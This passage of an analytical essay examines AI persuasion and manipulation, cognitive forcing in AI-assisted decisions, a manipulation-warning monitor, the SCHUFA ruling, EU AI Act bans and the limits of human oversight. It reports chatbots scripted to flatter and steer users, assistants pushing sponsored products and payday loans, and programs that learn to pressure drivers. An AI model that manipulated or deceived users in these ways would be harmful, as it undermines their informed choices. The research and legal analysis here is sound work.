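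*Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016) also reports a second experiment, which used similar cases with 237 Americans recruited online. It confirmed most of the earlier results, including the ranking of the strategies, and found no effect of age or gender. This time the researchers also asked about persuasion by machines in general, and 81 per cent of participants called it morally unacceptable. Participants' answers to this general question did not predict their judgements of the individual cases.

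### What the verdicts can show

Stock and colleagues' evidence does not establish their claim that the general view is a "prejudice" that plays no role when people assess real persuasive systems. Participants judged imaginary emergencies in which the machine's only purpose was to save lives. Someone who knows machine persuasion mostly from advertising can oppose it in general and, without contradicting themselves, make an exception when it is used to try to save five people. Also, 81 per cent gave the same general answer, which left only about 45 people for comparison, so a weak link between general and specific judgements would have been hard to detect.

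Trolley cases have an advantage over ordinary surveys because the aim stayed the same in each situation while the wording changed. Differences in acceptance must therefore come from the method of persuasion, which shows that people don't judge persuasion by its purpose alone. Even if a guilt-inducing message has good results, its designer should expect many users to object to it.

However, the cases leave out much of what matters in everyday use. The voice will never speak to Alex again, so losing Alex's trust would have no later effect, whereas a navigation program speaks to the driver every morning. Alex has seconds to act, while most people who read a product recommendation have time to check it. The participants also judged words addressed to someone else, and a person who would let a machine lie to Alex might object strongly to being lied to.

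Majority approval doesn't make a method of persuasion permissible. If 55 per cent of people find a lie acceptable, the other 45 per cent aren't therefore wrong, and the person who hears the lie still hasn't agreed to it. Opinion matters more directly when a designer wants to know what users would consent to, but then the designer must ask those users about that program.

### Matching the method to the person's morals

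Stock and colleagues propose designing systems that take such differences of opinion into account. They sorted the Americans into three groups. The first (33 per cent of the sample) saw no positive moral value in persuasion by machines. The second (38 per cent) was neutral about persuasion in general and fairly tolerant of lies. The third (29 per cent) was very positive about persuasion and preferred plain argument. An adaptive system could estimate a user's attitudes, perhaps from her personality, and pick a strategy she would find acceptable. They suggest that a doctor might resent an emotional appeal to live more healthily but welcome new medical evidence.

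The proposal answers the main objection to the golden rule because it replaces the designer's tastes with the user's. It would also spare people in the first group some messages they consider wrong. If the system treats the user's attitudes only as a limit on what it may do, it protects her more than a uniform policy would.

The danger is in treating them as permission. A system that lied only to the second group would still deceive 38 people in every 100, but it might receive few complaints, because it would have chosen the people least likely to object. In their earlier paper, Guerini and colleagues suggested maximising the impact of persuasion by targeting people who score high on the two dimensions they had found, one of which was general acceptance of persuasion. A company could use the same scores to find its easiest targets.

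The system would also have to build a moral profile of each user, and if it did so without telling her, the adaptation itself would be a hidden influence. Our driver could instead choose from a short list when she installs the program: facts only, reminders allowed, no appeals to fear. She would then know which methods to expect, and the program would not have to infer her morals from her personality. The list should not let her agree to be lied to, because she could not tell afterwards which of the program's statements to believe, including its account of her settings.

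## Keeping the decision with the human

A driver who has set her navigation program to give only facts may still take whichever road it lists first. The setting limits how the program can influence her, but it doesn't make her weigh the facts. Designers have tried to encourage people to think advice through by changing when it appears, what comes with it and how easily they can reverse a choice. European law requires companies to provide human oversight, among other duties, but critics say this oversight often protects nobody.

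### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason before going on. Medicine used the idea early, for example by requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis, but with mixed success. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals trained to recognise cognitive errors diagnosed written cases more accurately. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

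Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion at once. In the forcing designs, they either made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

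| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow wrong advice less often but did not make them more accurate overall. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its advice at once, and about 67 per cent with forcing. This loss offset most of the gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong. At these rates, forcing helps only if the adviser is wrong more than about one time in five, or if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

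On questions the AI got wrong, people without it did best, so forcing only partly offset the effect of its bad advice. On the whole task, which included choosing the replacement, the reduction in over-reliance could have been due to chance. No forcing design clearly beat the others, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

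Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, with errors planted in three of the tasks. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People missed fewer errors after identifying assumptions than after considering a changed step, although they found considering a changed step more helpful.

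Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions worked best, but neither question led to significantly different results from asking none. In the simple comparison, the group that considered assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. Once the researchers adjusted for personal traits and tasks, that group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions. They call the two analyses consistent despite this conflict, which makes both hard to interpret.

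Forcing can also fail when the stakes are high. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Forcing failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions research suggesting that forcing can increase automatic reliance on a computer and add to doctors' fatigue from constant alerts. A tired person can click or type a required answer without thinking, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts.

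### Confidence, detail and wording

A program can also help people judge its advice by displaying its confidence in that advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this significantly improved the match between people's reliance and the AI's correctness, but it made no significant difference in the meal experiment. The confidence figure can help only if it reflects how often the program is right. If the program reports 90 per cent confidence in every route, the driver has no reason to question one more than another.

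More detail doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single overall recommendation with advice broken down by type of input and explained in words. People rightly followed or rightly rejected the AI in 61.8 per cent of cases with the single recommendation and 66.9 per cent with the detailed advice. But the score rose because people followed the AI more often, and it was right in about three quarters of the cases. By the paper's figures, they followed right advice 77 per cent of the time instead of 68, and wrong advice 64 per cent instead of 56.

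Rewording advice may preserve more of a person's own judgement. In an experiment in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased program recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of program flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

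When a program raises a flag, the human still decides what to do about it, so the program can influence her only by changing what she believes about the situation. A false flag can still do this if she has no other information. A wrong travel time for the river road would mislead the driver in the same way.

Showing alternatives works at an earlier stage, by restoring options the program would have left out. In the airline tests by Maier and colleagues, asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. A designer could make such a table the default, so that users would not have to suspect bias before asking for one. But whoever builds the table still chooses its rows and columns. For example, a table that lists every road but compares them by number of junctions, and not by travel time, favours the motorway.

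### Disclosed interests and second opinions

The bookshop experiment with "Sponsored" labels suggested that disclosing who pays the adviser may not be enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people recognized that an assistant was steering them but still often chose the product it promoted. Disclosure probably works better with an easy way to act on it, such as a button that ranks the roads again without the operator's fee.

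A second adviser can give the user something to compare the first one's advice with, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose two programs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 68 per cent of cases, and when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent where they disagree most need the user's own judgement. If both programs run on the same model and make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80 per cent of the time, so their agreement makes the user more confident without making the answer more likely to be correct.

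The second program can also monitor the first instead of answering the same question. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who include Pattie Maes from the 1997 debates, built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate classifier detects manipulation. They tested it with 150 people, who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative turns for the chatbot, such as flattering the user, or describing one hotel enthusiastically and another flatly. The table shows how often people followed the recommendations that came with these tactics.

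| What participants got | Followed the manipulative recommendation |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a significant difference. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that was worse and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 13 per cent of those with dismissable warnings. Requiring a reply, a form of cognitive forcing, brought no clear extra benefit. However, the experiment had 30 people in each group, so it could have missed moderate effects of the briefings and the replies.

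People rarely flagged a message as manipulative, even when the warnings had reduced its influence. A company that judged such a tool by how many users flagged manipulation would therefore conclude that it had failed. The experiment measured how often people followed manipulative recommendations but not good ones, so it is unclear whether the warnings made them more discerning or only more reluctant. The choices were also imaginary, and the dog barked about four times per person at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation.

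Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their dog also persuades people. It changes what people do without making them more aware of why, so a company could use the same method to steer them. The researchers want independent auditors to check such monitors and the software to run on the user's own device, because a record of who yields to manipulation would be valuable to anyone wanting to exploit it.

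### Training people to resist

Training people could protect them even where no monitor is running. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers, and then picks the replies that would earn the highest reward. In doing so, the player learns how a model comes to flatter, appeal to emotion and repeat stereotypes.

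Of the 274 participants, about half played the game and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means and for no stated cause, and one recommended hotels while favouring some marked "Featured". Playing the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent compared with watching the video (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). Someone with a 50 per cent chance of giving in after the video would have a chance of about 37 per cent after the game, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 per cent to almost 50.

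Persuasion became less successful in all three situations, including the request for charity, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Someone who has learned to resist a swindler may also resist an exercise program she installed to keep her active. The researchers see signs of discernment in the amounts people agreed to pay. Among those who agreed, players of the game offered more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54 on average) and less to the agent without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the money was imaginary.

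People who had played the game rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did, by 6.17 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale, although it steered them towards featured hotels and relied heavily on biased information and claims of scarcity. This could be a warning, though Fan and colleagues see it as another encouraging result. The game raised people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, but this increase did not explain their resistance. Nobody has yet tested how long the effect lasts.

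### Undo and appeal

An undo function lets people correct a choice after they have seen its results. It also lowers the threshold at which a program should act instead of waiting. In the LookOut example, if an undo button reduces the harm of an unwanted appointment from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold falls from 56 to 30 per cent. The program then acts more often and makes more mistakes, and the user keeps control only if she notices them.

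Users never see some errors. The laptop buyer whose agent left out the deal at 84 euros could return the laptop within a week, but she wouldn't know that she had a reason to. An adviser's influence may also continue after it is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased system repeated its errors after they stopped using it.

An appeal lets people who can't reverse a decision themselves ask somebody else to decide again. Suppose a bank's program wrongly rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them appeal, and the reviewer overturns half of those rejections. Appeals then correct ten of the 100 errors. The bank could correct more by explaining its refusals, so that more of the applicants would know they had grounds to appeal. It could also correct more by having the reviewer judge each application before seeing the program's score, so that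 the reviewer isn't just taking the program's advice.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A company may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

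Companies have an obvious way around the word "solely", because having a clerk approve every refusal makes the process look less than fully automatic. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ.

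OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to intervene, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden.

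The Wiesbaden court saw that the law might leave OQ without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, while the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score was calculated. The court also observed that the score normally determines whether a lender will give someone a contract and on what terms, and asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself count as an automated decision.

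The CJEU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, not just the lender, then has to comply with Article 22. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

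The lender held the decision right, but the court based its ruling on effective control, which lay largely with the score. The court didn't specify how strong the score's influence has to be. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers presumably draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60 might have reached many of the same decisions from the applicants' incomes. To find out, a court would need to know what the bank would have decided if the score had been different, which is the comparison that experiments on advice make.

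Article 22 also covers only decisions that others make about a person. When our driver follows her navigation program, she makes the decision herself, and a longer drive is hardly a legal effect. Laws against manipulation are more relevant to her.

### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if several conditions are all met. The table applies these conditions to the false countdown that hurries our driver onto the motorway.

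| Condition in the AI Act | The false countdown |
|---|---|
| The system uses techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Yes, because the deadline is invented |
| The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision | Probably, because haste keeps her from comparing the roads |
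| The person therefore takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if she would have chosen the river road |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group | Hardly, if she loses six minutes |

The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday steering. Six minutes on each of 200 working days add up to 20 hours a year, and regulators and courts must decide whether that is significant harm. The requirement that a decision was changed is easier to prove for many people than for one. An experiment like the one in the bookshop can show that persuasion changed many shoppers' choices without identifying which shoppers were affected. This may be enough, since the ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour.

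The ban partly deals with the problem of intention in software that learns. If a program has learned to press drivers just before the exit, its operator can't escape the ban by arguing that nobody aimed to distort the drivers' behaviour, because having that effect is enough. But unless the techniques work below awareness, they must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and a company could still argue that nobody chose them.

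Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again materially distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but it need not hide or deceive. This provision might cover an assistant that pushes payday loans on people in financial distress, as the models Maier and colleagues tested did. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on these fines have applied since August 2025.

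A further law may deal with less harmful practices. In its work programme for 2026, the European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year to tackle manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on any proposal, so the act does not yet protect users.

### What human oversight requires

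Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer automatically. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

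These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amendments, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

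Article 14 gives overseers the means to intervene but doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that knowing oversight matters doesn't determine what form it should take, who should carry it out or at what stage. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. In the watchdog experiment, the warnings changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation, and the briefings beforehand had no clear effect on either.

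### The case against relying on an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that make people oversee government algorithms. He argues that most people can't do what these policies require. They follow wrong advice and override correct advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart.

He also objects that a failed safeguard can be worse than none. An agency that would struggle to justify letting a flawed algorithm decide welfare benefits can adopt it more easily by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the official approves nearly all of the algorithm's recommendations, it has much the same effect as it would alone, but the public has less reason to object. The agency and the software's vendor can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

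M. C. Elish describes this shifting of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. Years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

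An office can put someone in the same position without any emergency. A caseworker who has to process 900 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 30 seconds for each. She may have the right to reject any of them, and she signs every decision, but the people who set her quota and built the program determined how much judgement she could use.

Neither objection shows that human oversight must fail. People and AI together did better than either alone on the bird pictures that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, and a human may know something the program doesn't, such as that the police have closed a road. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency should have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should also be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

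### Testing the overseer's power

Testing oversight means giving overseers cases with known answers and counting both the wrong recommendations they accept and the right ones they overturn. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Its overseer corrects 15 of the wrong ones but also overturns 30 that were right, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 65. An agency that counted only the 15 corrections would report a success. If all errors are equally serious, oversight improves the results only when the overseer corrects more errors than she introduces.

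Such a test has to resemble the job. An overseer who catches errors when fresh and undistracted may miss them after the fiftieth case, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent did. An agency would therefore have to keep planting known errors in ordinary work, and check that nobody acts on the planted cases. Even a good result would apply only to the program, workload and kinds of error tested.

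A complementary reply assigns responsibility to whoever had effective control. If an overseer with 30 seconds per case could have caught only one in ten planted errors, it makes little sense to hold her fully responsible for missing a real one. The employer who set the pace and the company that built the program could have prevented far more errors at less cost, and they would have a stronger reason to do so if they had to pay for them. The SCHUFA ruling moves in this direction by placing legal duties on the company whose score the lender follows.

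Control is often shared, however, and an overseer who was never held responsible for errors might stop checking for them. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for errors that a careful person would have caught with the same time and information. A test with planted errors would help establish which errors those are, and usually only the organisation using the system can run one.
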